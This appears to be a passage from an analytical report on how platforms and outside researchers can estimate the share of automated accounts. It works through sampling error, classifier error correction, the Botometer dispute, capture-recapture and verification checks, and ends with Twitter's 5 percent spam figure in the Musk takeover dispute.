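A platform with hundreds of millions of accounts cannot have people examine them all, but it can have reviewers study a random sample or software score every account. The third premise holds if these methods, alone or together, give the automated share with a known error. A formula gives part of that error, but the rest depends on how well the reviewers or software recognise automated agents, which is much harder to determine.

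### Reviewing a random sample

The platform starts with a sampling frame, the list of accounts from which it will draw. To estimate the automated share of daily active accounts, the platform should include every account active that day, even those its filters have already flagged, and give each the same chance of selection.

A list of accounts that users find suspicious would be a poor sampling frame because it would over-represent prominent English-language accounts. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed over a million checks that people made between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts for signs of automation. The accounts they checked had a median of 591 followers, against 154 for a background sample of accounts that tweeted. About 62 percent of the checked accounts tweeted mainly in English,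 against 34 percent of the background stream.

Reviewers also need written rules for what evidence is enough to call an account automated and how to treat accounts that a person and software share. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, recommend that several people label the accounts independently using a public rubric. The rules should also cover undecided cases. If reviewers label 450 of 9,000 accounts automated and cannot decide about another 300, the share could be anywhere from 5 to 8.3 percent. Dropping the 300 assumes that they include the same proportion of automated accounts as the rest.

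Two reviewers then label the same accounts without seeing each other's answers, and a third may settle disagreements. The proportion of accounts on which the two agree can be misleading when agents are rare. Two reviewers who each picked 5 percent of accounts at random and called them automated would still agree on 90.5 percent of all accounts, because both would call most accounts human. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

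kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 97 percent of accounts, kappa is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose the reviewers settle every case and label 450 of 9,000 accounts automated, or 5 percent. (Twitter reviewed about 9,000 accounts a quarter.) Another random sample would give a slightly different result, and a 95 percent confidence interval describes how different. If the platform repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the share that the same reviewers would find by labelling every account. The margin on either side is:

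1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 9,000) ≈ 0.0045

The margin of error is 0.45 percentage points, so the interval runs from 4.55 to 5.45 percent. With 100 accounts, the margin would be 4.3 points. Halving the 0.45-point margin would take 36,000 accounts, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The size of the platform hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

The interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which accounts the platform drew. Suppose the true share is 10 percent, and reviewers recognise half of the agents and never mistake a person for one. They will label about 5 percent of accounts automated and report the same interval of 4.55 to 5.45. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A given error rate matters more for human accounts, because there are many more of them. If reviewers wrongly label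 2 percent of human accounts as automated, they add almost two points to the estimate. A high kappa does not rule out labelling errors, because a good imitation can fool both reviewers.

### Classifiers and the correction for their errors

A classifier is a program that learns from accounts already labelled human or automated and then scores new ones. Its user sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every account that scores above it. Sensitivity is the proportion of automated accounts that it flags, and specificity is the proportion of human accounts that it does not flag.

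Suppose that 5 percent of accounts are automated and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The results for every 100,000 accounts are as follows.

| | Automated | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8,750 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 90,250 | 91,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 8.75 percent of accounts, and 54 percent of those flags are wrong. The share is this high because people outnumber agents 19 to 1, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one person in 20.

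A platform that knows the two error rates can still recover the true share. The flagged share is the true share times sensitivity, plus the human share times the rate of false flags. Solving that equation for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

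Here it gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5 percent. A classifier can therefore produce an exact total even when it is wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

The formula gives an accurate share only if the error rates are still right. Suppose operators start using a better language model and sensitivity drops to 40 percent without the platform noticing. The classifier now catches 2,000 agents and still flags 4,750 people, or 6.75 percent of accounts in total. Using the old sensitivity, the platform calculates 0.0175 / 0.75, or about 2.3 percent, and reports that the share of agents has fallen by more than half when it has not changed. Specificity needs even closer attention, because an unnoticed slip from 95 to 94 percent, with sensitivity still at 80, raises the corrected figure from 5 to 6.3 percent.

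A platform can guard against this by having reviewers check accounts on both sides of the threshold. If they examined 4,500 flagged accounts and 4,500 unflagged ones, they would find that about 46 percent of the flagged accounts and 1.1 percent of the unflagged ones are automated. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives an estimate of 5 percent, with a margin of error of 0.31 points instead of the 0.45 from a simple random sample of the same size. If the classifier's sensitivity then drops to 40 percent, the reviewers find more agents among the unflagged accounts, so the estimate stays at 5 percent, but the margin widens to 0.49 points. This method doesn't need an old sensitivity figure, but it assumes that reviewers can recognise agents the classifier missed.

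### The dispute over Botometer

Academic estimates of Twitter's automated share relied heavily on Botometer, and researchers argued for years about what its scores meant. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, used an early version to estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots. Their sampling frame contained about 14 million accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and 90 times within three months, so it left out people who mostly read tweets.

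The range from 9 to 15 percent reflects differences in the classifier's training examples and is not a confidence interval. With 14 million accounts, sampling error would be less than 0.02 percentage points. The estimate was 9 percent when the classifier was trained on bots that earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts in 2009 and 2010, and up to 15 percent when it was trained on accounts that people had labelled more recently.

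Those labels were rough. The researchers and four volunteers judged 3,000 accounts in a little over half a minute each, with examples but no precise instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75 percent of accounts, with a kappa of 0.41. Measured against their labels, the classifier wrongly flagged 15 percent of human accounts and missed 11 percent of bots. At that rate, it would report 15 percent bots on a platform that had none. The false-flag rate across the whole platform was probably lower, because the 3,000 accounts included as many from the ambiguous middle of the scale as from the clear ends. But Varol and colleagues counted the accounts above a threshold without correcting for false flags, so their bot count includes an unknown number of human accounts.

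Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, surveyed seven studies and concluded that 9 to 21 percent of Twitter accounts engaged in spam, with an average of about 12.5 percent. This average is weaker than it looks because Ferrara had co-written six of the seven studies, so they were hardly independent. Five of them also each covered a single subject, such as the Catalan referendum or Covid-19, and accounts that join a heated argument may be unlike accounts in general. The survey reports an accuracy of 99.4 percent for one study, but in the passage Ferrara quotes from that study, the figure is the proportion of unscored accounts that Twitter had suspended.

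Ferrara discloses in his author note that he served as a trial expert on spam and false accounts in the lawsuit between Twitter and Elon Musk, but he does not say which side hired him. According to CBS News' *As Twitter's new owner, Musk gets his chance to defeat bots*, he was to be a witness for Musk, who wanted to prove that Twitter's figure of less than 5 percent was misleading. Ferrara told reporters that he had no real interest in who owned the company.

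The survey also reports a 2018 test in which Echeverría and colleagues ran Botometer on some 20 groups of accounts. It flagged under 3 percent of one type of bot and all of another. Later versions did better on several of these groups. Still, when a classifier's sensitivity depends so much on the type of bot, there is no single value to put into the Rogan-Gladen formula unless the user already knows the mix of bots on the platform.

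Pfeffer and colleagues used BotometerLite, a faster version of Botometer that looks only at profile information, and found that nearly 20 percent of accounts in one day of tweets scored above 0.5. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains that a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that the account is a bot. Scores around 0.5 often belong to accounts with characteristics of both bots and people. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that a fair assessment would need Twitter's internal database.

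#### The charge of circular reasoning

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that such estimates were circular. To minimize errors, a classifier should require stronger evidence to flag an account when bots are rare than when they are common. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming a share of bots, which is what the researcher set out to measure. Botometer's more cautious probability score assumed that 15 percent of accounts were bots, a figure taken from the 2017 estimate, which an earlier version of Botometer had produced.

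Gallwitz and Kreil illustrated the problem with followers of German political parties. An earlier study had used a strict threshold and reported that 9.9 percent of these followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil applied the same threshold in 2019, they got 52 percent. The more common threshold gave 67 percent. They saw no reason to think the followers had changed so much in 20 months.

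This criticism is fair for studies that simply count flagged accounts, but a corrected estimate can avoid it. If the classifier in the worked example had a higher threshold, with sensitivity of 60 percent and specificity of 99 percent, it would flag 3.95 percent of accounts instead of 8.75 percent, but the Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 5 percent. The researcher doesn't need to assume a share of bots, but does need error rates measured on accounts typical of the platform, which the studies that Gallwitz and Kreil criticised did not have.

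#### The manual check and the replies

Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected flagged accounts by hand. They took 109 at regular intervals from a list of 270,572 flagged followers of German parties and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, which was enough for Botometer to give a new account a score near the maximum. They then examined 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of these, 116 belonged to people or organisations, including several doctors or scientists, and showed no sign of automation. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of job openings. None of the 121 met their definition of a social bot, an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion.

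The check shows that most of the flags were wrong, but finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 2.7 percent, or roughly 7,000 of the 270,572. The check also gives little information about agents that Botometer had scored as human, because Gallwitz and Kreil did not inspect those accounts. In their separate test on known bots from the directory Botwiki, Botometer missed 61 percent. For a disclosure duty, the five harmless accounts also count, since the automated share includes honest bots.

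Another study they cite comes closer to what a platform would do. It hand-labelled 500 accounts drawn at random from the pandemic debate about masks and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29. If the labels were right, the true share of bots in that debate was probably below 0.6 percent, whereas counting flags would have given 5.8 percent.

Yang and colleagues, who developed Botometer, replied that critics were picking unfavourable examples, since anyone can choose a small set of accounts with many false positives and then argue that no detection tool works. They reported near-perfect results on their own labelled data, but conceded that accuracy may fall on unfamiliar accounts and that there is no agreed definition to check the labels against.

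Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, also joined Cresci in a longer answer. Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil tested public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, and condemned a whole field after examining one detector. They add that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling rules during their study, for instance to treat accounts that automatically post news headlines as human.

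The objection about public figures applies to one of the tests, in which Botometer flagged 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter, but not to the 109 and 121 accounts, which came from lists of ordinary flagged users. The complaint about labels is stronger. Cresci and colleagues call an account a bot if it is even partly automated, so an account that passes on Instagram posts through an app may count as one. If the test is instead whether a person chose each action, the label depends on whether the owner pressed the button to share each post. A different rule would change the labels of some accounts, but it would not reclassify most of the 116 as bots.

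The two sides differ less than their language suggests, and neither defends an uncorrected count of flags as a measure of the automated share. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and Yang and Menczer said in a 2022 essay published by Nieman Lab that estimating the percentage of bots on Twitter had become very difficult.

### Detecting accounts run by language models

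Botometer's training data mostly predates accounts that write with language models. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a new detector with 11 earlier ones on two collections of such accounts. Fox8-23 has 1,140 bots from Twitter and as many human accounts, and BotSim-24 comes from a simulated social network. Accuracy ranged from 49 percent, no better than guessing, to 98 percent for the new detector. One earlier method scored 97 percent on the Twitter accounts and 66 percent on the simulated ones.

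The new detector's 98 percent accuracy on the Fox8-23 test does not show how reliable its flags would be on a platform with fewer bots, because half of the test accounts were bots. The published scores imply that it caught 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people. On a platform where 5 percent of accounts are automated, a quarter of its flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

The Rogan-Gladen formula could correct for false flags if their rate were known exactly. But 4 false flags among 228 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.4 percent. If the true share is 5 percent, this uncertainty alone could put the corrected estimate anywhere from about 3.8 to 7.6 percent. A platform would need to test its detector on many thousands of human accounts to get a more precise estimate.

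The detector may also do worse on new accounts. When Wang and colleagues gave it only profile data, such as the creation date and follower count, it did as well as the full model on the Twitter accounts and better on the simulated ones. The human accounts in Fox8-23 were collected several years before the bots, so the detector may have learned to tell old accounts from recent ones. Cresci and colleagues warn that a model can pick up on how researchers gathered the accounts and then fail on accounts gathered differently.

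The text is a weaker clue. When the detector had to rely on signs of machine-written text, its accuracy on Fox8-23 fell to 82 percent, and it wrongly flagged about one person in four. Records of when an account posted, replied and reposted gave 88 percent accuracy on the Twitter accounts but only 55 percent on the simulated ones. Other researchers have turned to an account's history, which is harder to fake than its posts, according to Elmas. The results published so far show that detectors can separate known collections of AI-run accounts from known people, but they don't establish a sensitivity or specificity that a platform could use for its accounts in 2026.

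### What outsiders can still measure

Outside researchers have less access to data than they did when they argued about Botometer. The tool depended on Twitter's API, and as the company tightened access, public use fell from about 520 checks a day in June 2023 to none by early July. Botometer returned in September 2024, but Elmas reports that it provides only past scores. Pfeffer and colleagues collected their full day of tweets when the API was free to academics, splitting the work across 80 access tokens.

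Researchers can still study archived tweets, test detectors on published collections, inspect accounts they can see, and run their own bots to find out whether a platform stops them. Public suspicion also gives them some leads, since Elmas found that accounts that drew collective suspicion had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. None of these methods gives the current share of automated accounts, which requires a random sample of the accounts active now. The platform has the list of active accounts, along with login and device records that outsiders never had, even when access to tweets was free.

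## Finding the agents that detection misses

Even with full access to its own records, a platform can't directly count the agents that its reviewers and software mistake for people. It can try to estimate their number by planting accounts it knows to be automated, comparing what two detection teams find, asking a random sample of accounts to prove that a person is present, or following the market price of fake accounts. Each method relies on an assumption about the undetected agents, so its stated error is only as reliable as that assumption.

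### Planting known accounts

In a planted-account test, someone places known automated accounts or purchased fake engagement on a platform and records how much of it the platform catches. The proportion caught is an estimate of sensitivity, an input to the Rogan-Gladen formula. If a platform catches 500 of 1,000 planted agents and finds that 2 percent of its accounts are automated, the true share is 4 percent, provided that it flagged no people by mistake.

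The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research body in Riga, has run tests with purchased engagement since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 accounts of their own on seven platforms between September and November 2025, then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. They traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts and checked after five weeks how many the platforms had removed.

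| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks | Price of one fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 7.2 |

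The average removal rate was 50.4 percent, the highest in the series. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) reported 15 percent for the previous round, although the 2026 report gives 13 percent for that round. Much of the improvement came from VKontakte, a Russian network whose removal rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The results also depend on whether accounts or engagement are counted, since 70 percent of the fake engagement on VKontakte stayed online after nearly all the accounts behind it were gone.

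Removal rates are only a rough guide to sensitivity, because a platform may recognise a fake account and discount its likes without deleting it, and outsiders cannot see this. The rates also depend on how much the testers buy. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, who spent €58 in 2024, thought their test had probably escaped notice because it was so small.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X had removed 82 percent of the fake accounts on its own, but it removed only 2.5 percent of those reported. X may have ignored the reports, or its reviewers may have judged the accounts human. In the second case, a random sample labelled by the same reviewers would miss such accounts too.

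In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues got a test bot to post undetected on each of the eight platforms they tried, but they ran too few bots to estimate a detection rate. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth survived. If the attempts were independent, catching three out of four would be compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. On X the researchers ran only one account, and a single miss is compatible with almost any detection rate. Each bot also posted little more than the word "test", so the study could not show whether platforms recognise an agent that argues about politics.

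A planted-account test is accurate only if the planted accounts resemble the real ones. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older and newer ones for the StratCom report. It found that older spam bots mostly interact with each other, while newer ones use AI to write a few fitting comments under posts by journalists and influencers. Most of the accounts StratCom bought were of the older type.

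Suppose a platform catches half of the purchased bots it plants, but only one in ten AI agents. If real agents are an even mix of the two, it catches 30 percent of them. A detected share of 2 percent then means a true share of 6.7 percent, rather than the 4 percent the platform would estimate from the planted bots. The platform could plant AI agents as well, but it can copy only the ones it knows about, and it would still have to guess the mix. A regulator that planted the accounts would face the same problem.

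### Comparing two detection teams

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate the number of faults in a program, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). A platform could use it to estimate the number of automated agents by having two detection teams work separately.

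Suppose one team finds 600 agents, the other finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The first team has found 300 of the second team's 500, or 60 percent. If it finds 60 percent of all agents, its 600 imply a total of 1,000:

total = (600 × 500) / 300 = 1,000

The two lists contain 800 different agents, so 200 have escaped both teams.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. This is false if some agents are easy for both teams to find. Suppose the platform has the 1,000 crude agents of the example and another 1,000 AI agents that neither team can recognise. The teams still find 600 and 500 agents, with 300 on both lists, so the estimate is still 1,000, although the true total is 2,000.

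Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give a way to express this error. Their measure is the odds ratio, which is 1 if the two teams' finds are independent and higher if agents that one team finds are easier for the other to find. In the example, 300 agents are only on the first list, 200 only on the second and 300 on both, so:

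agents missed by both = odds ratio × (300 × 200) / 300

With an odds ratio of 1, the teams missed 200 agents and the total is 1,000. With 3, they missed 600 and the total is 1,400. The case with 1,000 invisible AI agents corresponds to an odds ratio of 6. The three counts fit all of these odds ratios equally well, so a platform cannot tell from them which is right. Sun and colleagues, who were estimating how many people inject drugs in Brussels, suggest choosing a plausible range for the odds ratio and reporting the resulting range of totals. A platform that could defend a range of 1 to 6 would report 1,000 to 2,000 agents.

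A third team would help somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that combine hospital records with other registers, recommends at least three sources, because with only two, researchers cannot tell whether the sources depend on each other. But agents that no team can recognise are missing from all three lists, so the overlaps cannot be used to estimate how many there are. The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in cryptocurrency spam and another in political accounts, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will imply a large hidden population that may not exist.

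Estimating the number of fake accounts from the overlap between two samples has produced one apparent underestimate on Twitter. In *The Many Faces of Link Fraud*, Shah, Lamba and colleagues (2017) bought followers for pairs of dummy accounts from eight sellers. One seller, Devumi, delivered 1,360 followers to one dummy and 1,354 to the other, with a 2.4 percent overlap. Assuming that Devumi picked followers at random from its whole stock, the researchers estimated that it held 55,719 fake accounts. A New York Times investigation later put the stock at 3.5 million or more, over 60 times as many, according to The Irish Times' *US company sells over 200 million twitter followers*. The stock may have grown between the two estimates, but Devumi may also have filled both orders from a small part of it, since every account it delivered had its language set to US English.

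### Asking accounts to prove that a person is there

The two previous methods depend on someone recognising agents. A platform can instead draw a random sample of active accounts and require each to pass a test that is easy for a person and hard for software, such as a puzzle, a code sent to a phone or a scan of an identity document.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts are tested, and 900 pass, 40 fail and 60 don't answer. If everyone who doesn't answer is a person, the automated share is 4 percent. If they are all agents, it is 10 percent. Sampling error widens the range to about 3 to 12 percent. Testing 100,000 accounts would remove most of the sampling error, but if the same proportion didn't answer, the gap between 4 and 10 percent would remain.

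Current platform checks can't show how many agents escape detection because they don't use random samples. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports that X requires flagged accounts to complete a test showing that a real person is using them. Reddit also checks only accounts it already suspects. The results show only how often these suspicions are correct.

People have reasons not to answer. *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* (Sanders, 2026) reports that when Reddit announced age checks in December 2026, many users said they would consider deleting their accounts if they had to provide government ID. Angry comments don't show how many people would refuse, but they make it unsafe to count everyone who ignores a request as an agent. A platform could raise the response rate by suspending accounts that don't answer, but an anonymous activist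 selected at random could then lose their account.

Visual puzzles used for verification exclude blind users, and document checks exclude people without documents. Radivojevic and colleagues note that charging for verification may deter bots but shuts out people in poorer communities. In October 2023, X began testing a $1 annual fee, along with phone verification, for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines who wanted to post or to like posts.

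Verifying a sample of accounts intrudes much less on privacy than verifying every account. A sample of 10,000 from 200 million accounts would affect one account in 20,000, and an outside verifier could tell the platform only whether each one passed. A stronger check catches more agents but requires more personal data and probably leads more people to refuse.

The biggest weakness, as with Reddit's checks, is that whoever passes can hand the account back to software. In the 2024 study, the researchers had to verify a phone number once to prove that their account on Threads, Meta's text-based network, wasn't a bot. The account then ran automatically without further checks. The owner of an AI assistant could likewise pass the test honestly, then let the assistant go back to answering messages.

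If the operators of 30 agents had taken the test themselves, 30 of the 900 passes in the example would belong to automated accounts. The range would then be 7 to 13 percent instead of 4 to 10, so 10 percent is not a true upper limit. A platform could repeat the check whenever an account posts, which would make it less convenient to hand the account over to software, but people would find this much more intrusive than a single request.

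### The price of a fake account

Outsiders can also follow the market in which operators buy accounts. Most platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who registers. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want to open fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer (COTSI, *Methodology*).

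University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification. Prices also rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. On Telegram and WhatsApp, a visible phone number reveals the country, so a campaign needs local numbers. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

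The price of fake accounts can serve as an index of automated activity only if we assume we know why it moves. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret a higher price as a sign that a platform is making fake accounts harder to create, which should mean there are fewer of them. The Cambridge researchers interpret higher prices before elections as a sign of more demand, which should mean there are more. Both can be right in their own cases, but a price rise alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

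Better enforcement could even lower the price of fake accounts, because buyers will pay less for an account that will probably disappear within weeks. This may partly explain why fake accounts in the StratCom data cost about 1 cent on X, which removed 82 percent of them, and 7 cents on TikTok, which removed only 4 percent. Changes outside the platforms also matter. In September 2025, vendors stopped offering verifications registered in Russia after a Russian law banned registering accounts for third parties.

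Quality also varies between sellers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. The index also leaves out agents that never use the market, such as assistants on their owners' genuine accounts and agents run by state operations with their own infrastructure. It can't produce a percentage, but an auditor has reason to ask questions if a platform reports fewer agents while sellers offer more of its accounts at lower prices.

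### The range a platform could state today

Suppose reviewers label 5 percent of a random sample of 9,000 active accounts automated. Sampling error alone gives the range of 4.55 to 5.45 percent calculated earlier. Suppose also that tests on known people show that the reviewers wrongly label at most 1 percent of them, and planted-account tests suggest that they recognise at least half of all agents. The true share of automated accounts could then be as low as about 3.6 percent, if the reviewers miss no agents and wrongly label 1 percent of people, or as high as 10.9 percent, if they miss half of the agents and wrongly label no people.

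The lower end of this range is more reliable than the upper end. It depends mainly on how often reviewers mistake people for agents, which a platform can measure by testing reviewers on many known human accounts. The upper end depends on the assumption that reviewers recognise at least half of the agents. If they recognise only a quarter, the upper end is about 22 percent. No published test establishes the true proportion for AI agents that imitate people, and a platform's private tests would cover only the types of agent it thought to plant.

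The third premise therefore holds for the lower limit but only conditionally for the upper limit. An honest platform could state that between 4 and 11 percent of its active accounts are automated, assuming it recognises at least half of them, and publish the tests that support this assumption. If the reviewers' figure rose from 5 to 6 percent, readers couldn't tell whether the true share had grown. A rise from 5 to 15 percent would be too large for these errors to explain, unless the reviewers had also become much better at recognising agents.

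## The dispute over Twitter's 5 percent figure

Every year from 2013 until 2022, Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5 percent of its users. It never published the number its reviewers had found, the range of error around it, or their labelling rules. In 2022 Elon Musk gave the figure as his reason for delaying his $44 billion purchase of the company. The dispute reached a regulator and two courts, and an appeal is still pending in December 2026. No independent party has published a check of the figure.

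### The figure from 2013 to 2021

The estimate dates from October 2013, when Twitter filed the disclosure document required before a company sells shares to the public. Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake* quotes the passage. Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up less than 5 percent of its 215 million monthly active users, or fewer than about 10.75 million accounts. It said that its user numbers came from internal data "that has not been independently verified", and that the spam estimate was based on a sample and on "significant judgment". Moore records that Twitter also warned that the true number could be higher.

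Critics objected at once. The Drum's *Twitter claims 5% of accounts are fake, after pre-flotation purge* (2013) mentions reports that as many as 20 percent of accounts were fake. The Register (2013) complained that Twitter had confused fake accounts with spam accounts, since most fake accounts never send spam and exist to inflate someone's follower count. Ferrara notes that such accounts do little once they have followed a customer. An account that nobody logs into for a month no longer counts as a monthly active user, so it can keep inflating a follower count without affecting Twitter's percentage.

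The wording barely changed over the following years. In May 2018 Twitter said it was identifying more than 9.9 million potentially spammy or automated accounts a week. Moore points out that this comes to about 515 million a year, over four times its daily users, while the reported share stayed below 5 percent. As with Facebook's removals, the two numbers are compatible if most of the accounts were short-lived. But "less than 5 percent" is only an upper limit, so the share could have risen from 1 percent to 4.9 percent without any change in the sentence investors read.

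In 2019 Twitter replaced monthly users with mDAU, its count of daily accounts that could be shown advertising, and applied the same 5 percent figure to it. In the last quarter of 2018 Twitter had 321 million monthly users but only 126 million mDAU, so 5 percent now meant at most 6.3 million accounts instead of 16 million. Twitter also told investors that it stopped counting an account in mDAU once it determined that the account was spam or fake. The published share therefore covered only the spam that Twitter's filters had missed and its reviewers had later recognised, not all spam on the platform.

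### The takeover and the post of 13 May

Twitter announced on 25 April 2022 that it had accepted Musk's offer of $54.20 a share. To make the offer more attractive, Musk had waived due diligence, the inspection of a company's records that a buyer normally carries out before signing.

Three days later Twitter corrected its mDAU for the previous three years. Since 2019 people had been able to link several accounts and switch between them, and when someone used one account, Twitter had counted all the linked ones as active. This overstated mDAU by 1.9 million accounts in the last quarter of 2021, or less than 1 percent. The error had nothing to do with spam, but it made the denominator of the spam estimate wrong for three years, and no one outside the company was able to notice.

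*Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2026), which Quinn Emanuel filed for Musk after he lost at trial, gives his side of the next two weeks. Twitter's finance chief, Ned Segal, outlined the company's method for estimating spam at a meeting on 6 May, and Musk's team asked for the underlying data. Two days later Musk wrote to his banker that if the share of real daily users was "more like 50% or lower", Twitter had misrepresented its value. Twitter sent a four-sentence written answer on 12 May, and Segal later testified that it repeated what he had said at the meeting.

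The next morning Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he received details supporting the 5 percent calculation. Twitter's shares fell 9.7 percent that day to $40.72, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). Musk then posted that he was still committed to the purchase.

Elon Musk announced that his team would test a random sample of 100 followers of Twitter's own account, and said he chose 100 because it was Twitter's sample size. This was misleading, since Twitter reviewed about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter. A sample of 100 is far too small to test a figure of 5 percent, and the followers of one corporate account are not a random sample of daily users.

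### How Twitter said it measured spam

Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, explained the method in a series of posts on 16 May. Every quarter, he wrote, Twitter drew thousands of accounts at random from mDAU, and more than one person reviewed each account. The reviewers applied Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation, using public information as well as private data such as IP addresses, phone numbers, location and browser type. Agrawal said the private data mattered most for avoiding false accusations, because an account with no photograph and a string of digits in its name may look like a bot but belong to a real person.

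He added that the internal estimates for the previous four quarters had all been "well under 5%". He said outsiders could not reproduce them because they could not see the private data or know which accounts counted as mDAU on a given day. Musk replied with a pile-of-poo emoji, then asked how advertisers could know what they were getting for their money.

The procedure Agrawal described is sound in outline. Twitter sampled 9,000 accounts a quarter, so sampling error was small. The open question was how much spam the reviewers failed to recognise. Agrawal mentioned error margins but did not publish them, and he did not say whether Twitter had ever tested its reviewers on accounts it already knew to be spam or genuine.

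Because of the labelling rules, the estimate left out well-behaved bots but included accounts that people ran by hand. Ferrara quotes the four behaviours that Twitter's policy treated as spam: commercial spam, inauthentic engagement, coordinated attempts to influence conversations artificially, and coordinated harmful activity. Only the description of coordinated influence mentions automation, alongside the use of multiple or fake accounts.

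On 17 May Musk posted that fake or spam accounts could make up much more than 20 percent of the total. He said that his offer had assumed Twitter's filings were accurate, and that the deal could not "move forward" until Agrawal proved the 5 percent figure.

### The SEC's questions

The SEC wrote to Agrawal on 15 June. According to CTV News, it asked Twitter to disclose the method behind the 5 percent figure and management's judgements and assumptions. It also asked why Twitter had not found a "material weakness", given that the mDAU error had lasted three years. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's internal controls serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go undetected.

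Twitter's lawyers replied on 22 June, and the letters became public in August. Twitter said that it "already adequately discloses the methodology" (Reuters, 2022). According to Business Standard, it described the figure as the share of false or spam accounts in its samples, averaged over the months of a quarter. Such an average can hide a short surge. If spam made up 2 percent of accounts in two months and 8 percent in the month of an election, the quarterly average would be 4 percent, and Twitter could truthfully report less than 5 percent.

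Twitter responded that the mDAU overstatement had affected no other key metric and "had no impact on Twitter's financial statements", in a passage quoted by NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. This response exposes a gap in the existing system. American controls over financial reporting protect a company's accounts, which don't include its user count, even when investors rely on that count more than on some figures in the accounts.

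Business Standard noted that such letters can be routine. The SEC's staff had asked Twitter to describe its method more fully, to the extent that it was material. This request did not test the estimate, and nothing in the correspondence suggests that the staff examined any accounts.

### The Delaware case and the rival estimates

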